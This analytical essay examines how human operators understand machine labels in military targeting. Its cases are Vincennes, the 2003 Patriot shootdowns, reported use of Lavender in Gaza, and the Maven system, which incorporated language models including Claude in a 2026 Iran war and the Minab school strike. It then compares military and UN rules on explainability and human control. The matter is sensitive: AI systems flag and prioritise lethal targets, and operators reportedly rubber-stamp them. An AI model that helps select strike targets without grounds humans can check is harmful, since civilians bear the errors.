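The boats in such a test would not react to the operators, whereas an enemy would. Bunting, Selcon and colleagues (1997), in *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, dealt with this by having military pilots fight each other in a simulator, with displays that showed the missile ranges of both aircraft, of the enemy only, or of neither. In a second round of the harbour experiment, an opposing team could choose the decoys and signals after learning what the operators' display showed. By then, the operators would have used the system for several weeks, long enough to form habits that the opposing team could exploit.

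## What operators understood of machine classifications in combat

Combat cases lack the controls of an experiment, but they involve real misclassifications and real danger. They are also a biased sample, because inquiries follow disasters and nobody investigates the times when an operator doubted a label and held fire. The cases therefore can't show how often operators catch errors, but they do allow a closer look at what a particular operator saw, what was missing, and whether an explanation could have changed the decision.

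Official inquiries examined two cases from before armed forces used machine learning in targeting. The crew of an American cruiser misread correct measurements in 1988, and American missile batteries acted on incorrect labels in 2003.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar with computers and displays. The ship was fighting Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The flight lasted about seven minutes. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Captain William Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned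 of the possible threat.

A sailor, not Aegis, labeled the airliner an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that the system's sensor data were accurate and that identifying the type of aircraft was a job for humans. The sailor had sent an electronic query, to which aircraft reply with a code, and received a military code that, according to US intelligence, Iranian F-14s were using. But he had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply probably came from a fighter on the ground.

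*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, describes how two further checks failed. A sailor looked for the airliner in the published timetable but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the flight had left 27 minutes late. Rogers then asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, and was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of track 4474, but the computer had by then reassigned that number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. The airliner, now track 4131, was climbing.

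The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported at the time that the inquiry blamed the crew for misinterpreting correct data about the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. If Cox is right about the track numbers, that explains only part of the error, because the system had the right altitude but had moved it to a track number that the captain did not know to ask for. Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling of all and wrote that the inquiry could not reconcile the crew's reports with the recorded data.

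Two short additions to the display might have helped. One is the basis for the label, for example "F-14: one military reply, query aimed at Bandar Abbas". The other is whether the contact was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended looking at ways to put this on the ship's large screen, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The first report of a descent reached Rogers only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, so he would have had time to read only something as brief as an arrow.

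Crowe doubted that better information would have changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". It would still have been flying towards the ship from a military airfield without answering warnings, and an F-14 does not have to send a military code. But Crowe was not neutral. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out that he had first told the public that the plane was diving outside its air corridor, whereas the inquiry found that it was climbing inside it.

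The experience of Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, is evidence against Crowe's view. Carlson also heard that the contact was an F-14, but he noticed that it gave off none of an F-14's radar signals and was climbing steadily. He pointed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, and nothing happened. He concluded that it was an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

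Carlson's conclusion shows that there was evidence against the F-14 label and that a commander could reject it in the time available. It does not prove that Rogers could have done the same, because Carlson was not in a gun battle. One officer on Vincennes also suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else there questioned the label.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was coming in to land, killing its crew of two. The system itself had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a threat to the battery's own radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile.

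A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria as the jet began its descent. The jet also failed to respond to the electronic query, probably because its transponder had lost power, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that might have worked.

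The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet when its path changed. A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

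Engineers had written Patriot's criteria and could read them, so the system was not opaque in the way a neural network is. The crew could have received a faithful explanation, such as "speed and descent match an anti-radiation missile; no reply to query", and it would have made the label more convincing. They needed to know that a friendly jet coming in to land could meet the same criteria. They also needed a wider view of the air traffic, which the battery lacked because its communications equipment had not arrived.

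### Lavender in Gaza

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to pick out members of armed groups in Gaza, comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Wolf notes that the article's factual basis is disputed and uses it as an illustration without assuming that it is correct.

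According to Abraham's sources, Lavender learned the features of known militants and then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents. These features included being in a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address. The system rated people from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as targets. Early in the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred proposals by hand and judged about 90 per cent correct. The army then approved wider use.

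The officers said they then spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They rejected women as obvious mistakes, since the groups had no known female operatives. Nobody required them to find out why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked the people on the list and alerted operators when they reached home.

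The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Israel has also argued, in Wolf's paraphrase, that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets just as they would without AI. Nobody can check the sources' account or the military's without the records of individual decisions.

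If the sources are right, the 20-second check could remove only some of the errors. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, 30 of whom are women. The check removes the 30 women and leaves 70 errors among 970 men, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 7. The officers cannot find the remaining errors with this check, however carefully they perform it, because all 70 people wrongly proposed are men.

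The 10 per cent figure also depends on the definition of a militant. One source told Abraham that the training data had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the officers who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants.

A short explanation would probably not have been enough to fix the review, because weak proxies such as a change of phone prove little on their own. The officer would also need contrary evidence, such as a civilian job that explains the man's contacts, and time to weigh it.

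### Maven in the Iran war

Palantir makes the Maven Smart System for the US military. Besides classifying, the system combines data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources on one screen, where users can view possible targets and pass them on for review. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which the software identified potential targets and moved them into a workflow for commanders. Stanley said that people used to do this by hand across eight or nine separate systems.

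During the war the United States began against Iran in February 2026, Maven also contained large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Lyngaas's sources say that such tools searched the data and flagged potential targets. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) adds that Maven with Claude helped to prioritise them. A language model can therefore influence which sites reach a reviewer, and how soon, without classifying any images.

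Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject, gives the best-known figures for the increase in speed. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, and that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the language models and 5,000 with them. These figures count targets processed, not attacks. General Michael Kurilla, the former head of US Central Command (Centcom), was referring to attacks when he said that the command had built a system able to handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war.

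#### What speed does to checking

Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

This is a secondhand account of one man's experience. It is unclear how many of the items he accepted were wrong, or what later checks there were. His behaviour has at least two possible explanations. He may have had nothing to check because the screen gave no reasons, in which case reasons would help. Or he may have stopped checking because the items usually looked right, which is automation bias, and he might then have ignored the reasons too.

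Manson thinks that the ability to cross-check is eroding, and a hypothetical example shows why. If a team of 20 reviews every target the software processes, and each member works 12 hours a day, the team has 240 hours a day for review. That allows about 14 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than three at 5,000. The team would need 100 people to keep the 14 minutes at the higher volume.

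If Maven saves an hour of collecting files on a target, a commander can spend that hour examining the target or finding more targets. Faster software leads to shorter checks only if the commander chooses to find more targets and doesn't add reviewers.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

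The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows painted walls and a football pitch. Stewart and Ali used the school's website to establish that it was next to the compound (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Anyone who had looked could have found strong evidence that the building was a school.

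#### What officials say went wrong

The rest of the account is less certain because it comes from unnamed officials who described an internal Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. They said the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The old classification went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

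Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists, but Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes. The officials said that some people at Centcom relied too much on the software's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the attack, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence for facts that would disqualify a target.

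Centcom had also cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed in its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime because it was indiscriminate, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN council that had received the report.

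The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike remains unpublished. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials wanted to hold it until after the midterms. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, indicates that by late November the Pentagon had still not given the causes.

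#### Whether AI contributed

No public evidence suggests that a model classified the school as a military building. According to the officials, the wrong label was years old and came from a database that people were supposed to keep up to date. Targeting without AI can lead to a similar mistake, as it did when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

AI may still have contributed in other ways. The software may have ranked the site highly, but it is not public whether a model or a person put it on the list for the first day. Another possibility is the over-reliance that the officials alleged. If staff skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, the software made the error more likely even though it worked as designed. In NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, David Petraeus, a former CIA director, said he believed a human had decided with help from AI, which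 is compatible with all of these possibilities.

An explanation of the label could have been very short, for example "Revolutionary Guard facility, according to a database entry last reviewed in [year]; newer pictures available". It is not known whether Maven already displayed such dates, so staff may have either lacked the warning or overlooked it.

Lack of time is a weak excuse here. Looking at a recent satellite picture of each of 1,000 targets for five minutes would take about 83 hours of work. Ten people could do that in a long day. The one person left on the civilian harm team would need a week of twelve-hour shifts.

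### How the cases compare

| Case | Source of the wrong label | Time to decide | Independent evidence | Ability to reject the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A sailor who linked a military signal to the airliner | Under five minutes | The climb on the ship's own radar, the timetable, the captain of Sides | Full authority, but in a battle and with unidentified contacts assumed hostile |
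| Patriot (Tornado) | The system's own criteria | About one minute | Very little at the battery | Could hold fire, but had learned to trust the system |
| Lavender, as reported | A learned rating | About 20 seconds | Raw intelligence that officers did not have to read | Could reject anyone, but routinely rejected only women |
| Minab, as reported | An outdated database entry | Minutes to prepare the list | Satellite pictures, the analyst's note, the school's website | Several stages of review at which someone could have removed the site |

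Summers considers automated air defence the closest earlier parallel to AI in targeting, but the parallel is misleading about time pressure. The crews of Vincennes and the Patriot battery had to decide before an approaching aircraft reached them, and waiting could have killed them. The school had stood in the same place for years, and the 20 seconds per person in Gaza, if the report is accurate, were set by policy. Wood's argument that combat leaves no time for explanations is therefore much stronger for air defence than for a list of planned targets.

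Rejecting a label also has different consequences in each case. Rogers thought he would risk his ship by holding fire, whereas the attackers would have lost very little by taking one doubtful building off a list of more than 1,000.

#### What the cases mean for the four views

Minab is the strongest case for showing operators checkable grounds for a classification. The age of the database entry was a reason to doubt the label, and a single picture could have shown whether it was right. Vincennes also supports showing grounds, since the label was based on one reply from the direction of an airfield. But the ship's computers had the correct altitude throughout, so a display of grounds has to put contrary evidence where a busy operator will see it. Patriot is a case against relying on grounds alone, because the battery had hardly any independent evidence to display.

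The cases offer little support for giving operators an accurate explanation of the model. No model produced the F-14 label, and apparently none produced the label on the school. An accurate explanation of why Maven recommended the site might have been "Revolutionary Guard naval facility, high priority", which would have repeated the error. An accurate explanation could have exposed the flaw in the Patriot criteria, but the people who could have used it were the engineers and planners who had months to narrow the criteria before the war. Lavender might be an exception, since an accurate explanation could show an officer that a rating depended on one weak cue, but the officer would need more than 20 seconds to think about it.

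The Patriot case strongly supports Wood's view that operators need to know when a system fails. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited for the Tornado's path to change. The reports on Minab also support it, because the staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence misunderstood what it could do. The Lavender case is the main evidence against it. The officers reportedly knew that about one proposal in ten was wrong, but they could not tell from this figure which proposals were wrong. The army treated the figure as a reason to go ahead.

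The view that understanding depends on the person and the task explains why correct information so often failed to help. Carlson had the right answer about the airliner, but Rogers didn't hear it. The analyst who noticed the new walls in Minab recorded them where the people choosing targets would not look. In both cases somebody understood the target, but the person who had to decide did not.

This view also suggests that Centcom could have tested its staff before the war by putting a few outdated entries into a practice list and counting how many they caught. Staff who relied on Maven to check the entries would have learned that checking was their own job.

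## What armed forces, states and international bodies require

Several armed forces already require people to understand the AI they use. Most of their rules require an "appropriate" understanding and leave someone else to define it. How such a rule would affect the operator off the harbour depends on whether it applies to her software, who has to understand what and by when, and how anyone checks.

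### Which texts cover software that only advises

The best-known rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They cover autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers software that points out possible targets if it is part of such a weapon, but excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

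The directive would apply if the US Navy built the boat classifier into a ship's missile system, but apparently not if the classifier ran on a screen in the harbour office, even if the operator radioed every label to the same ship. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate dictionary, so a lawyer might still argue that the office screen is part of the ship's weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, although the agency has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

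The department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader. They refer to its AI capabilities in general, which includes decision support.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) would clearly cover the harbour classifier, because its list of covered systems includes decision-support tools and software that detects and identifies objects for surveillance. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, apply to AI in defence generally. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It also applies generally and expressly counts decision support as military AI, but it is not legally binding.

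### Who has to understand, and what

The explainability clause in Directive 3000.09 is mainly about experts. It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023) notes that this clause was new and connects it with the rise of deep learning. Because the clause says "by", relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology, but nobody has to explain it to the operator. An engineer who can describe the network and its training images seems to satisfy the clause without explaining why the system assigned a particular label.

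A different clause covers operators, and the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained it in almost the same words. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they perform and which the system performs, and it must give feedback on the system's status. A screen with clear buttons and a status light could meet these requirements without showing why the system classified a boat as armed.

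The directive's training rules would help the operator more. They require the armed services to teach operators and commanders how a system's autonomy works, what it can do and where its limits are, including when an enemy tries to defeat it. This is close to Wood's view that operators need to know when a system fails.

The 2020 "Traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and the methods for operating it. The Political Declaration similarly asks states to ensure that their relevant defence personnel can see and audit methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. This transparency would help an investigator find out that few of the training pictures showed trawlers. The Declaration also asks states to train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well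 enough to make judgements in context and to reduce automation bias.

NATO's principle of "Explainability and Traceability" requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, but it doesn't specify who must understand them. It also refers to verification and validation by NATO or its members, so an auditor's understanding might be enough. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 kept the principle and put more emphasis on a shared testing network. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *The JAPCC AI Handbook* aims to give commanders a clear understanding of what AI is and how armed forces can apply it, but commanders can't learn from such general knowledge how a particular classifier behaves in haze.

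#### What Britain requires and what it recommends

The British principle of "understanding" comes closest to addressing the operator's problem because it requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand a system's outputs as well as the system itself. Designers must build in ways to make this possible. AI Knowledge Tree's training card *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development* counts operators and decision-makers among the relevant individuals.

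The detailed rules weaken this requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that it can be difficult or impossible to explain an individual decision in terms a person can understand. It holds that effectiveness and performance are what matter, and that testing can establish the overall level of risk. On this reading, an operator understands an output if she knows how reliable such outputs are.

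The ministry uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. The provisions that matter most to the harbour operator divide as follows.

| Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Identify everyone who deals with the system and work out how much understanding each group needs | Give each group explanations that suit its needs |
| Define the conditions in which the system performs acceptably, and tell operators what they are | Design models that explain their outputs and show how uncertain they are |
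| Monitor the system's performance and surroundings during use | Identify other sources of information, and where they come from, when the system advises an operator |
| Train and supervise staff until they are competent | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |

The compulsory column mostly covers the system's general performance. Almost everything that would help the operator judge this particular boat is in the recommended column, including the other sources she could use to check the label. A project team has to consider these recommendations and apply them as far as possible, but it can leave some out without breaking the rules.

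### When the duty applies, and how anyone checks

Most of these duties must be met before an operator has to judge a classification. The US directive requires three senior officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that trained operators can readily understand its interface and that the training is adequate. This review covers only certain autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons, which most resemble decision support, are exempt, although the armed services must still test them and certify their operators' training. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

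The British rules apply throughout a system's life. Project teams assess the ethical risk, and the risk that remains after precautions determines who must approve the project, up to ministers in exceptional cases. The boards of the ministry's main organisations must submit a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

A team that cannot comply may adapt the rules if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The ministry describes the rules as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state". Outsiders would struggle to judge how close a project has come to that state, because the accompanying risk assessment toolkit is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*.

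NATO has produced less so far, though the British rules mention that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The Political Declaration has no inspectors, so each state judges its own compliance.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy adds pressure to move quickly. Military Times reports that it calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and for redesigning military workflows around current AI capabilities. The strategy did not replace the directive, which Military Times still described as a requirement in September. But a department that wants both speed and understanding has to retrain operators each time a model or workflow changes.

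### What humanitarian organisations want

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) deals with decision support and leaves autonomous weapons to a separate campaign. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting the moratorium, states would have to require predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in all systems, and keep the speed and scale of operations within users' cognitive capacities.

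These conditions draw on all four views, but the recommendation does not set a level for any of them. A supplier could call the harbour system explainable because it produces heatmaps, even if they do little to help the operator.

The briefing is more precise about what prevents understanding. It lists technical opacity, secrecy, missing information about the data, procedural causes such as poor documentation or too little time, and the interaction of sensors, classifiers and screens. An explanation generated by the classifier addresses at most some of these causes, and would not show the operator, for example, that the receiver had been dropping messages all night.

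Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot choose a method that shortens the time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse. The argument applies to planned targets, but not when an approaching missile limits the time.

The moratorium is harder to assess because, depending on what "basis" means, it might cover only attacks that rest on a label alone or any use of AI in choosing a target. Under the second reading, a navy could not use software that compares satellite pictures and flags that a supposed barracks now has a playground.

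Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This demand concerns effects, which a commander might foresee in an empty stretch of sea without knowing how the weapon classifies each object. For decision support, the ICRC holds that humans must make the legal determination. They need a fuller understanding in this case, because the determination depends on facts about the target.

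### The talks at the United Nations

The main UN talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft text proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants objected that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

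The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and the treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had also proposed negotiations.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. It adds that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. The treaty's 128 members decide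 by consensus, so a few can block the rest.

Even a binding agreement along these lines would probably not cover the harbour system, because a human decides what to do with its labels. A separate UN process does include decision support. General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 about military AI in general, and the Human Rights Watch briefing was a contribution to them.

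### Approval without understanding

On 16 September 2026, witnesses testified about military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass laws. Their main concern, according to Military Times, was that a person can be formally responsible for a strike without having had enough information, time or ability to question the recommendation behind it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance.

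The commission opened with a case from Iraq. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an army squad leader in Kirkuk, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A classifier that labelled them "armed men firing" would have been right, and a faithful explanation could have listed the gun and the muzzle flash as reasons for the label. Neither would have included the panic Ellison saw in the man's face, so an approval process also has to allow for evidence that the software doesn't collect.

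The witnesses wanted different things checked. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Mysyshyn wanted tests under realistic time pressure that also show whether operators can interrupt the system. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

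Feldstein's question matters for every rule that depends on knowing a system's limits. If nobody records which targets turned out to be wrong, instructors cannot teach operators how often the system fails in combat. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which current law does not specifically require. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May that funding for a civilian harm data platform had ended, which may make such data harder to collect.

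### How the texts compare

| Text | Covers decision support? | Who must understand what | When | How compliance is shown | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense directive | Only as part of a weapon system | Relevant personnel: technology and data. Operators: interface and limits | Mostly before use | Tests and certified training; senior review for some autonomous weapons | When the system fails |
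| US "Traceable" principle | Yes | Relevant personnel: technology, development and operating methods | Development and deployment | Methods and documents that staff can audit | Depends on the person |
| NATO principle | Yes | Nobody named; applications must be "appropriately understandable" | Not stated | Reviews and validation by NATO or members | Unclear |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Defence personnel: methods and documents. Users and approvers: capabilities and limits | Development and training | Each state judges itself | When the system fails |
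| UK Ministry of Defence rules | Yes | Relevant individuals: systems and outputs | Throughout the system's life | Risk assessment, approval, yearly statements | Depends on the person, with performance as the fallback |
| Human Rights Watch proposal | Yes | Users: enough to question an output | Before the moratorium ends, then in every use | States would have to set requirements | All four |
| ICRC position of 2021 | No, autonomous weapons only | Effects that people can understand, predict and explain | Design and use | A treaty ban | When the system fails |

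None of the governments' texts requires that the operator be able to see the grounds for a particular label. The British recommendation to identify other sources of information comes closest. None clearly requires a faithful account of how the model produced a label either. Even the US clause on explainable technology does not mention individual outputs.

#### A system that complies and a label nobody understands

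Suppose a supplier sells the harbour system to a navy that follows all the governments' texts. Its engineers can explain the network and have documented the training pictures. The buttons are clear. The operator has taken a course and knows that the system makes more mistakes in haze. The navy has analysed her role and decided that she needs to know the error rates but not the reasons for individual labels.

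On a slightly hazy evening, the screen shows "armed patrol boat" and a score of 0.80. The operator doesn't know that the label is based on a deck shape and a missing signal, or that the boat's looping course is evidence against the label. She can't tell whether this is one of the mistakes her training warned her about. The navy could still plausibly argue that it has complied with every text, because each lets it decide what is appropriate or who is relevant.

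Someone could challenge that case under the British principle, which does mention outputs. But the navy could answer that the operator understands the output as belonging to a type that is right about half the time, and the ministry's remarks on unexplainable decisions would support that answer.

### Flexible wording or measurable requirements

Rule-makers have good reasons to write "appropriate". The British rules and the Political Declaration cover personnel software as well as targeting, and no single level of understanding would suit both. Detailed rules also become outdated. If a ministry had made heatmaps compulsory in 2018, its navy might still have to buy them. A general duty lets armed forces switch to a better method without waiting for a new directive.

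Vague wording also makes agreement possible. States that would never accept a common test for operators have endorsed a declaration about auditable methods. The declaration at least gives their officials and parliaments something to cite.

The drawback is that the organisation that wants to use the system usually decides what is appropriate. The Arms Control Association made a similar criticism of the US directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clarifying the phrase. A commander under pressure to go faster can honestly conclude that a shorter course is appropriate, and an outsider has no standard to prove her wrong.

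A contract could set a measurable requirement that an outsider can check, for example that trained operators, working at realistic speed, must reject at least 30 of 40 wrong labels. It would also need to set a minimum number of correct labels that operators must accept.

The number of wrong labels in a test matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 75 per cent and an operator catches only 60 per cent of wrong labels. She would pass almost half the time on a test with four wrong labels, but about 4 per cent of the time on a test with 40.

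Test results can also be misleading. A supplier might fill the test with errors that are easy to spot, or train operators to recognise the 40 pictures. An armed force might take a pass as a reason to stop looking for new kinds of failure. Someone other than the supplier would therefore have to choose the errors and replace them regularly, ideally with mistakes from recent operations.

Flexible policies can be combined with measurable tests, and the existing texts already allow this. The US directive instructs officials to turn the ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements". The British rules oblige project teams to write requirements based on users' needs, with criteria for accepting or rejecting the system. The general policy can keep the word "appropriate" if the contract for each system defines it for the operator's task.

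Armed forces have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret, because an enemy who knew which errors operators miss could reproduce those errors. But a ministry could disclose that it runs such a test, who chose the errors and whether operators passed, without publishing the pictures.
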